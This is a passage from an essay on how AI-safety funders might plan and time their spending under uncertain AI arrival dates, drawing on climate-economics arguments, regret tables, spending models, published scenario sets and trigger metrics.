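Delaney makes another argument for giving short timelines more weight, called "firefighting". If takeover is much more likely when AI arrives early, most catastrophes happen in futures where AI comes early, and the typical catastrophe comes earlier than the typical arrival of AI. Damage weighting means weighting each arrival date by the harm expected from it. The table applies this to 1,000 possible futures, using invented numbers.

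| When advanced AI arrives | Futures | Chance of catastrophe | Catastrophes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By the end of 2028 | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| 2029–2034 | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| 2035–2044 | 300 | 5% | 15 |
| Later | 200 | 5% | 10 |

The median arrival date is the end of 2034, but 80 of the 135 catastrophes (59%) follow arrivals by the end of 2028. In order of arrival date, the middle catastrophe is at about the 17th percentile of the timeline. Delaney suggests the real figure might be around the 20th.

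This depends on the later worlds being fairly safe. If a pessimist puts the chances of catastrophe at 90%, 80%, 70% and 70%, there are 770 catastrophes, and the middle one is at about the 46th percentile, close to the median. Damage weighting therefore gives pessimists hardly any reason to focus on short timelines, though it gives optimists a strong one.

It also can't replace the priority rule, because it counts the catastrophes that happen whether or not money could prevent them. If half of the 80 early catastrophes were already unavoidable, a funder could work on only 40. A funder that has already included the higher risk in its estimate of risk reduction shouldn't also multiply by the damage, because that would count the same danger twice.

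### Weitzman's argument about extreme warming

The economist Martin Weitzman made a related argument about climate policy, which economists had mostly judged by central estimates of the damage. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he argued that the extremes could matter more than everything else in the calculation.

Weitzman estimated about a 5% chance of eventually passing 10°C of warming, and about a 1% chance of passing 20°C, over roughly two centuries in which governments tightened their policies only gradually. He combined 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide and added a rough allowance for gases released by thawing soils, so his estimates don't depend on the coal use assumed in RCP8.5. He called them "unbelievably crude" and not based on hard science.

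These estimates imply a 4% chance of warming between 10 and 20°C and a 1% chance of warming above 20°C. If warming above 20°C would do more than four times as much damage, it accounts for more of the expected loss despite being less likely. Whether the same is true of even more extreme outcomes depends on how quickly their probabilities fall. On a bell curve, they soon fall so fast that a planner can safely ignore anything beyond a certain point. In a "fat-tailed" distribution, they fall much more slowly, and the damage may grow faster than the probability shrinks.

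Weitzman expected fat tails wherever people have little experience of extremes, because they can't tell from a limited record how often very rare events happen. He proved that, under certain assumptions about risk and uncertainty, the expected loss has no limit, a result he called the dismal theorem. Climate policy would then be more like insurance against catastrophe than an investment. In one of his examples, a society that places a very high value on survival would give up about 83% of its consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life.

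Weitzman didn't say exactly how much more cautious climate policy should be, but he thought anyone who leaves the extremes out of a cost-benefit analysis should have to explain why those extremes don't matter. He listed "runaway computer systems" among a handful of other dangers that might be comparable, and guessed that climate change was more worrying than any of them.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the theorem would justify spending too much to avoid very unlikely disasters. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines that deflecting an asteroid would cost $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's assumptions, the world should pay however small the chance of a collision, even if it has a million zeros after the decimal point. In practice, societies accept tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive. Nordhaus also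 argued that ice-core records rule out warming of more than about 12°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide, and that such a limit is enough to keep the expected loss finite.

Nordhaus's other objection is more useful for a funder. The theorem describes how bad things might be, but it doesn't include any policies. If an unstoppable asteroid could destroy the Earth, the expected loss would be enormous, but it wouldn't affect what anyone should do, because the risk reduction in the priority rule would be zero. Nordhaus still agreed with Weitzman that extreme events are sometimes extremely important.

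Funders need Weitzman's argument about unlikely catastrophes less for fast AI than for extreme warming, because fast AI is no longer a remote possibility. The argument would also be weaker for AI. Damage can keep growing with each extra degree of warming, but a takeover in 2027 isn't obviously worse than one in 2035. A fast timeline is more dangerous mainly because it makes a takeover more likely, and that probability can't exceed 100%.

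A fast timeline can deserve extra weight for being more dangerous, but only up to a limit, because the chance of a takeover can't exceed 100%. If that chance is 10% on a slow timeline, it can be at most ten times as high on a fast one, and if it is 50%, at most twice as high. At ten times the risk, a fast timeline with a one-in-three chance of happening could deserve most of a funder's attention. One with a one-in-a-thousand chance would count for no more than a slow timeline with a 1% chance, unless money could do much more good on the fast one.

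## What could a funder plan on instead of one scenario?

If a funder plans for advanced AI in 2027 and it arrives in 2040, the funder will have rushed money to projects that could start at once and dropped slower ones that would have produced results in the 2030s. The people it funds may also have told politicians to expect advanced AI in 2027, which would make those politicians harder to persuade in 2035.

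*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models a scenario, not a forecast, in which the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders increase the money available for AI safety from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028. In that scenario, the field can use only $0.92 billion of it well in the first year. Funders who spent it all at once would probably waste much of the other $5.9 billion.

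A funder could also make the opposite mistake and plan for 2040 when AI arrives in 2027. Its savings would then be useless, and the doctoral students it funds would still be taking courses. *We need unhobbled donors*, a May 2026 LessWrong post by someone who works in AI safety policy and communications, argues that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late. New researchers need time to become useful, and new organisations need years to earn politicians' trust. The author is confident that donors should give sooner but less sure how much it matters.

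*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) uses a model of how fast to spend to estimate the benefit of correcting a mistaken view of AI timelines. It compares a view with a median of 2027 to one with a median of 2039. A funder who was nearly certain of the later view, learned that the earlier one was right and changed its spending would raise its chance of success by about 40%. Correcting the opposite mistake would raise it by about 20%. These are relative gains, so a 40% gain takes a 20% chance of success to 28%.

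On those figures, being late does about twice as much harm as being early. But the result depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. In the hardest version of the model, Cook found the largest gains from correcting mistaken confidence in short timelines. That is probably because a hard problem needs a lot of accumulated work, and a funder who spends everything early can't pay for it.

### Three plans and two worlds

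A funder can plan for more than one arrival date. Suppose it has three plans. The fast plan pays for tests of current AI models and advice to governments, the slow plan pays for doctorates and basic research, and the mixed plan pays for some of each. The table shows how much good each plan would do, in invented units, if AI arrives soon and if it arrives late. Regret is how far a plan falls short of the best plan in each case.

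| Plan | Benefit in a fast world | Benefit in a slow world | Regret in a fast world | Regret in a slow world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 10 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Slow | 2 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Mixed | 7 | 8 | 3 | 2 |

The mixed plan is never the best choice in hindsight, but its largest regret is 3, compared with 7 for the fast plan and 8 for the slow plan.

Regret ignores how likely each world is. If *p* is the chance of the fast world, the expected benefits are:

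- Fast plan: 10*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 7*p*
- Slow plan: 2*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 8*p*
- Mixed plan: 7*p* + 8(1 − *p*) = 8 − *p*

The mixed plan beats the slow plan when *p* is above about 29%, and it beats the fast plan when *p* is below 62.5%. A funder whose estimate falls between those figures should choose the mixed plan, and doesn't need a more precise estimate. Without a mixed plan, the best choice would switch from slow to fast at about 47%, so a funder whose estimate moved from 45% to 50% would have to replace its whole programme.

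Outside that range, hedging considerably reduces the expected benefit. If the chance of a fast world is 90%, the fast plan has an expected benefit of 9.3 and the mixed plan 7.1.

### When hedging spreads money too thin

The mixed plan looks good partly because its scores rest on an unstated assumption that the first half of each programme's budget does more than half of its good. That is realistic for a large funder that makes its best grants first. If half the money always did half the good, splitting the budget evenly between the fast and slow plans would yield 6 in the fast world and 6.5 in the slow one, instead of the 7 and 8 shown in the table.

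Splitting the money may be wrong for a small funder. Suppose a group that tests AI models and a project on verifying AI treaties each need $8 million a year to hire enough people to be useful. A funder with $10 million that gives each $5 million gets nothing from either, and would do better to pick one.

Later in the 2022 debate about spending, the question became how the chance of success changes with preparation. In the model Cook built with a colleague, it follows an S-shaped curve. Early work achieves little, later work achieves a lot, and eventually there is little left to gain. Under this model, a community with a tenth of the money should save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve.

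The objection is stronger for a single funder than for the whole field. Ten small funders can hedge by specialising, with some backing fast projects and others slow ones. *We need unhobbled donors* similarly argues for having many donors with different views, because the dominant strategy might be wrong. But the field has no hedge if all ten funders read the same forecasts, put the chance of a fast world at 55% and back only projects suited to that world.

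Specialising also won't help if the shortage is of people rather than money, because a funder could then afford both plans but might not find enough people to run either. In Chuzeville's model, the field can't use a full year's funding until 2033, and about $20 billion builds up in the meantime.

### How fast to spend

A funder could also plan on the whole distribution of possible AI arrival dates instead of a single date. For each year, the funder would multiply the chance that AI arrives then by the chance that the work done by then is enough to make it safe. The sum over all years is the total chance of success, and the best spending schedule maximizes it.

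An example with invented numbers shows why the median isn't enough. Suppose there are only three possible years in which AI could arrive, and a funder can spend its money quickly or slowly.

| AI arrives in | Chance of success if the funder spends quickly | Chance of success if it spends slowly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 50% | 30% |
| 2032 | 55% | 60% |
| 2040 | 55% | 75% |

Two forecasters may both have a median of 2032 and yet need to spend differently. If one gives the three dates chances of 30%, 40% and 30%, spending slowly succeeds 55.5% of the time and spending quickly 53.5%. If the other gives them chances of 45%, 30% and 25%, spending quickly succeeds 52.8% of the time and spending slowly 50.3%.

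In a simple early model, one funder decides once a decade how much of the field's money to spend on safety research. The funder doesn't know when AI will arrive or how much research will be needed, and both follow distributions with a long tail of high values. Everyone dies if too little research has been done when AI arrives, but if there is enough, the leftover money also has some value. With a median arrival date around 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% of the money a year. With a median only ten years away, it is 5% a year for the first decade. With a median a century away, the best plan is to spend nothing for 50 years.

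*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a more detailed model, also with a single funder, who starts with $4 billion. Unspent money grows by 20% a year at first, slowing to 8.5%. The funder can spend on research or on influence over AI developers. Research lasts much longer than influence, which has a half-life of about 2.8 years, so only about 3% of the influence bought in 2026 would remain in 2040.

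The table shows the best average spending rates for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's money each year.

| How hard it is to make AI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that the community was spending at most 3% a year, which is below every figure in the table. The best plan for a hard problem is to spend fastest if AI is near and slowest if it is far away. With decades left, the funder can let its money grow until there is enough to make a difference.

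These results look more precise than they are. The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". The model leaves out research that other people pay for, which Cook and his co-author consider its biggest weakness, especially for long timelines. It also assumes that spending can't delay AI, although some funders pay for campaigns to delay it.

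The amount of money available was also uncertain. More than half of the wealth behind the $4 billion estimate belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed weeks after the model came out. Halving the starting money in the model cuts the chance of success from about 32% to 22%.

The best spending rate rises as the arrival of AI gets closer, so the forecasts made in 2026 would push it up. In 2022, a median forecast of 2030 meant that AI was eight years away, and now it means less than four. The AI Futures Project thinks automated AI research will probably arrive next year, and a funder who accepts that forecast should probably spend more than 35% a year.

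The expected increase in funding is also a reason for existing donors to give sooner. If funding rises 17-fold in 2028, a dollar saved until then will add to more money than the field can yet use. Cook and Corlouer experimented with new donors arriving and doubted that it would change their results much, but a 17-fold jump is an extreme case. The jump may also not happen, because it depends on when Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation can sell their shares and what they choose to fund. Anthropic's stock market listing in November has at least made its founders' shares easier to sell.

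A high spending rate can still exceed what the field can use. Spending 35% of the $4 billion in the 2022 model comes to $1.4 billion a year, while Chuzeville estimates that the field could use only $0.92 billion well in 2028. The model leaves out this limit because its returns to spending stay the same over time. A funder who applies the model's highest rates would first have to pay for the organisations and training that make such spending useful.

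### Seven scenarios with separate jobs

A funder needs dates for the spending models, but it also needs to know what kind of world its grants would operate in. Climate researchers' new scenarios are a useful template because each has a stated purpose. The temperatures below are Hausfather's central estimates from a simple climate model.

| Scenario | What happens | What researchers can use it for | Warming in 2100 |
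| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Governments roll back climate policy, and emissions go as high as is plausible | Studying severe impacts and the limits of adaptation | 3.3°C |
| High-to-Low | Emissions stay high until mid-century, then fall to net zero by 2100 | Studying what happens if the world acts very late | 2.8°C |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | Measuring what further policy would achieve | 2.9°C |
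| Medium-to-Low | Emissions follow Medium until 2040, then fall to net zero by 2100 | Studying a shorter delay | 2.3°C |
| Low | Warming probably stays below 2°C | Studying what that goal requires | 1.8°C |
| Very Low | Warming passes 1.5°C by as little as is plausible | Studying the most ambitious cuts | 1.6°C |
| Low-to-Negative | Warming overshoots further, then the world removes carbon dioxide from the air | Studying which impacts are reversible | 1.7°C |

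The Medium scenario is the baseline for measuring new policy, but Van Vuuren and colleagues warn against treating it as the most likely future. They also ask modelling groups to give all seven scenarios the same top priority, which should make it harder for one to become the default because it is convenient.

An AI version could start from the latest measurements of what AI can do. A medium scenario might assume that the current rate of progress continues under the laws in force on a stated date, and a high one might assume that AI research accelerates as fast as the evidence allows. Scenarios that change course would be especially useful to funders. In one, companies could race until 2028 and then slow down after a serious accident. A funder could use that scenario to check whether the researchers and treaty proposals it pays for would be ready when politicians suddenly wanted them.

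The template fails in one respect, because AI planners can't assume that their most extreme scenario is less likely than the middle ones. Some forecasters now think that very early automation of AI research is more likely than not. Planners would need to state the odds of each scenario, or at least say which ones they consider more likely.

### The AI scenarios that already exist

Governments and think tanks have published several sets of AI scenarios. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has five, which the office hopes departments will use as a "shared baseline". *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper, describes four. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five, each with two endings.

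| Source | Range | Probabilities | Information up to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centre for Future Generations | From a plateau to an intelligence explosion | Considered, but left out | April 2025 |
| Hobbs and colleagues | From no further progress to AI that matches or beats people at most things | None | October 2025 |
| Government Office for Science | From a slowdown to AI that beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Outside the project's scope | Published June 2026 |

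None of the three sets gives probabilities, so a funder can't use them alone to choose between the fast, slow and mixed plans. Giving every scenario equal weight doesn't solve this, since the probabilities would then depend on how many scenarios each set has. A take-off would get a 20% chance in the British set, which has five scenarios, and acceleration would get a 25% chance in the OECD set, which has four.

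Counting the scenarios in which a plan works is no better, because a plan that works in four of the five doesn't therefore have an 80% chance of working. The Centre for Future Generations narrowed its 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether 20 countries sign a binding AI safety agreement. From the 512 possible combinations of answers, the researchers discarded those that were inconsistent, implausible or of little use to policymakers. For example, they left out worlds where anyone can download powerful AI and nobody misuses it on a large scale, although they didn't think such worlds unlikely.

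Hobbs and colleagues come closest to giving odds. The experts they consulted mostly described progress by 2030 that fits the two middle scenarios, in which progress slows or continues. Some also found acceleration plausible, while others doubted that AI would match people even within decades.

The OECD scenarios also show how quickly a set of scenarios can become outdated. Each includes a rough projection of the length of software task that AI can complete half the time. The paper puts the starting length in 2025 at 2.3 hours in one place and 3.6 in another. In the stalled scenario, the length doubles once and then stops growing. Even in the accelerating scenario, the first doubling takes at least six months. So none of the projections allowed for much more than five to seven hours by February 2026, when the paper came out. By then, the length had reached about 12 hours, according to METR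 figures that the Government Office for Science cites.

By this measure, AI was ahead of all four scenarios in the month of publication. This doesn't mean the fastest scenario will come true, because these projections were only one input and the scenarios also cover abilities such as creativity and handling robots. But a funder who treated the four scenarios as the full range of possible progress would already have been wrong.

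The date of the fastest scenario also depends heavily on how much faster each doubling is assumed to happen than the last. Hobbs and colleagues use 10%, a figure they call relatively arbitrary, which leads to their accelerating scenario by 2030. At 30% the scenario would arrive in 2027, at 3% in 2034, and with no acceleration in 2037.

### Choosing a plan that works in most futures

Robust decision making is a way to use scenarios when people can't agree on the odds. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, developed it for problems such as water supply, where a reservoir has to work in a climate that nobody can predict precisely. The planner starts with a plan instead of a forecast:

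1. Decide what result would be acceptable.
2. Test the plan in many futures, often thousands of computer simulations with different assumptions.
3. Find out what the futures where it fails have in common.
4. Change the plan to deal with that weakness, and test it again.

If the funder in the regret table sets 6 as the lowest acceptable benefit, only the mixed plan passes in both worlds. If we add a third world, in which AI arrives soon but companies stop letting outsiders test their models, the mixed plan's benefit might fall from 7 to 3, because much of its work depends on that access. The plan is then vulnerable to a loss of access rather than to an early arrival date, which a debate about the median date would not have revealed. The funder could fix this by paying for research on models that anyone can download, or by supporting a law that guarantees access for testers.

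Cook and Corlouer tested spending strategies in simulations with many different inputs. The strategies that worked across a wide range of those inputs also involved spending more than the community did in 2022, so their case for faster spending doesn't depend entirely on correctly predicting when AI will arrive.

The Government Office for Science recommends scenarios for "deep uncertainty", which it says more data or probability calculations can't resolve. That claim is too strong for AI timelines. METR's data from Anthropic changed several forecasts within days, and a funder who is 90% sure of fast AI progress should choose differently from one who is 30% sure. Robust decision making also depends on which futures the planner includes. If a one-in-a-million future can rule out a plan, the method, like minimax, gives too much weight to unlikely outcomes.

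### Trigger points

A funder can also decide in advance what would make it change its plan. For example, the town with the flood wall might agree to move its pumps to the riverbank when the water at the bridge reaches three metres, so that nobody has to argue about the forecast while the river is rising.

For AI, a funder could watch the three measures below. The threefold speed-up is the Centre for Future Generations' threshold for automated AI research. The other triggers are illustrations.

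| Measure | Recent figure | Possible trigger | Change to the budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length of software task that AI completes half the time | Up to 27 hours in November 2026 | 57 hours | Release fast grants that the funder has already approved |
| How much AI speeds up AI research and development | About 1.7 times at Anthropic | 3 times | Move most uncommitted money to the fast plan |
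| Growth in the computing power of the largest training run | More than fourfold a year since 2010 | Less than 2.5-fold for two years running | Move money to the slow plan |

The task-length figure comes from Kinniment and colleagues at METR, who used a new and harder set of tasks. A trigger of this kind needs careful wording because "a month" could mean about 160 hours of work, while Hobbs and colleagues count it as 730 hours, including nights and weekends. Going from 160 to 730 hours takes more than two doublings, or about nine months at the recent pace.

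The trigger is 57 hours because funding decisions take time. *We need unhobbled donors* reports that good projects often wait three to six months for one. If the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it grows 2.8-fold in six months. A funder that wants its grants to arrive when AI can do a 160-hour working month therefore has to act at about 57 hours. At the recent pace, AI would reach 57 hours in about four months. Approving the grants in advance would let the funder wait longer.

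The speed-up of research is the most relevant measure of a fast takeoff, but the 1.7 figure is uncertain and rests on one company's data. A funder might wait to move most of its money until evidence from a second company confirms the speed-up.

Computing power matters because it can reveal a slowdown, and without a trigger for slowdowns the budget could only shift towards the fast plan. In the Centre for Future Generations' plateau scenario, the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year, compared with 3.5-fold in its take-off scenario. But the Centre points out that companies could make AI much better without larger training runs, so a funder should check the other two measures before acting on this one.

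In Cook and Corlouer's model, a funder who learns exactly when AI will arrive, and can spend 10% of its money in the last six months, does 36% better than one with no warning. With a year's notice and 20% of the money, the gain is 56%. Cook later accepted the economist Philip Trammell's criticism that this part of the model is "subtly problematic", but had not recalculated the results at that point. Real triggers are also much less reliable than a warning that gives the exact date.

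### How often to revise the plan

Climate modellers replace their scenarios every six or seven years, but AI planners can't wait that long. The Government Office for Science developed its first AI scenarios in 2023, published them in April 2025 and replaced them 14 months later. The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times between April and November 2026. The Centre for Future Generations found that even one or two months of AI development could change its projections substantially.

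A funder can update its forecast often without changing its budget each time. Cook found little or no benefit in adjusting the spending schedule when the probability of short timelines changes by less than ten percentage points. Even a move from 40% to 60% made very little difference. According to the regret table, a funder whose estimate rose from 35% to 55% this year should have kept the mixed plan throughout.

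Quarterly reviews would catch most changes in the three measures, with an extra review whenever a trigger is close. But researchers who lose a grant when the funder changes course may leave the field before the funder wants them back. A funder who followed every change in opinion would have cancelled slow projects in early 2025, looked for new ones that autumn, and cancelled those in 2026.
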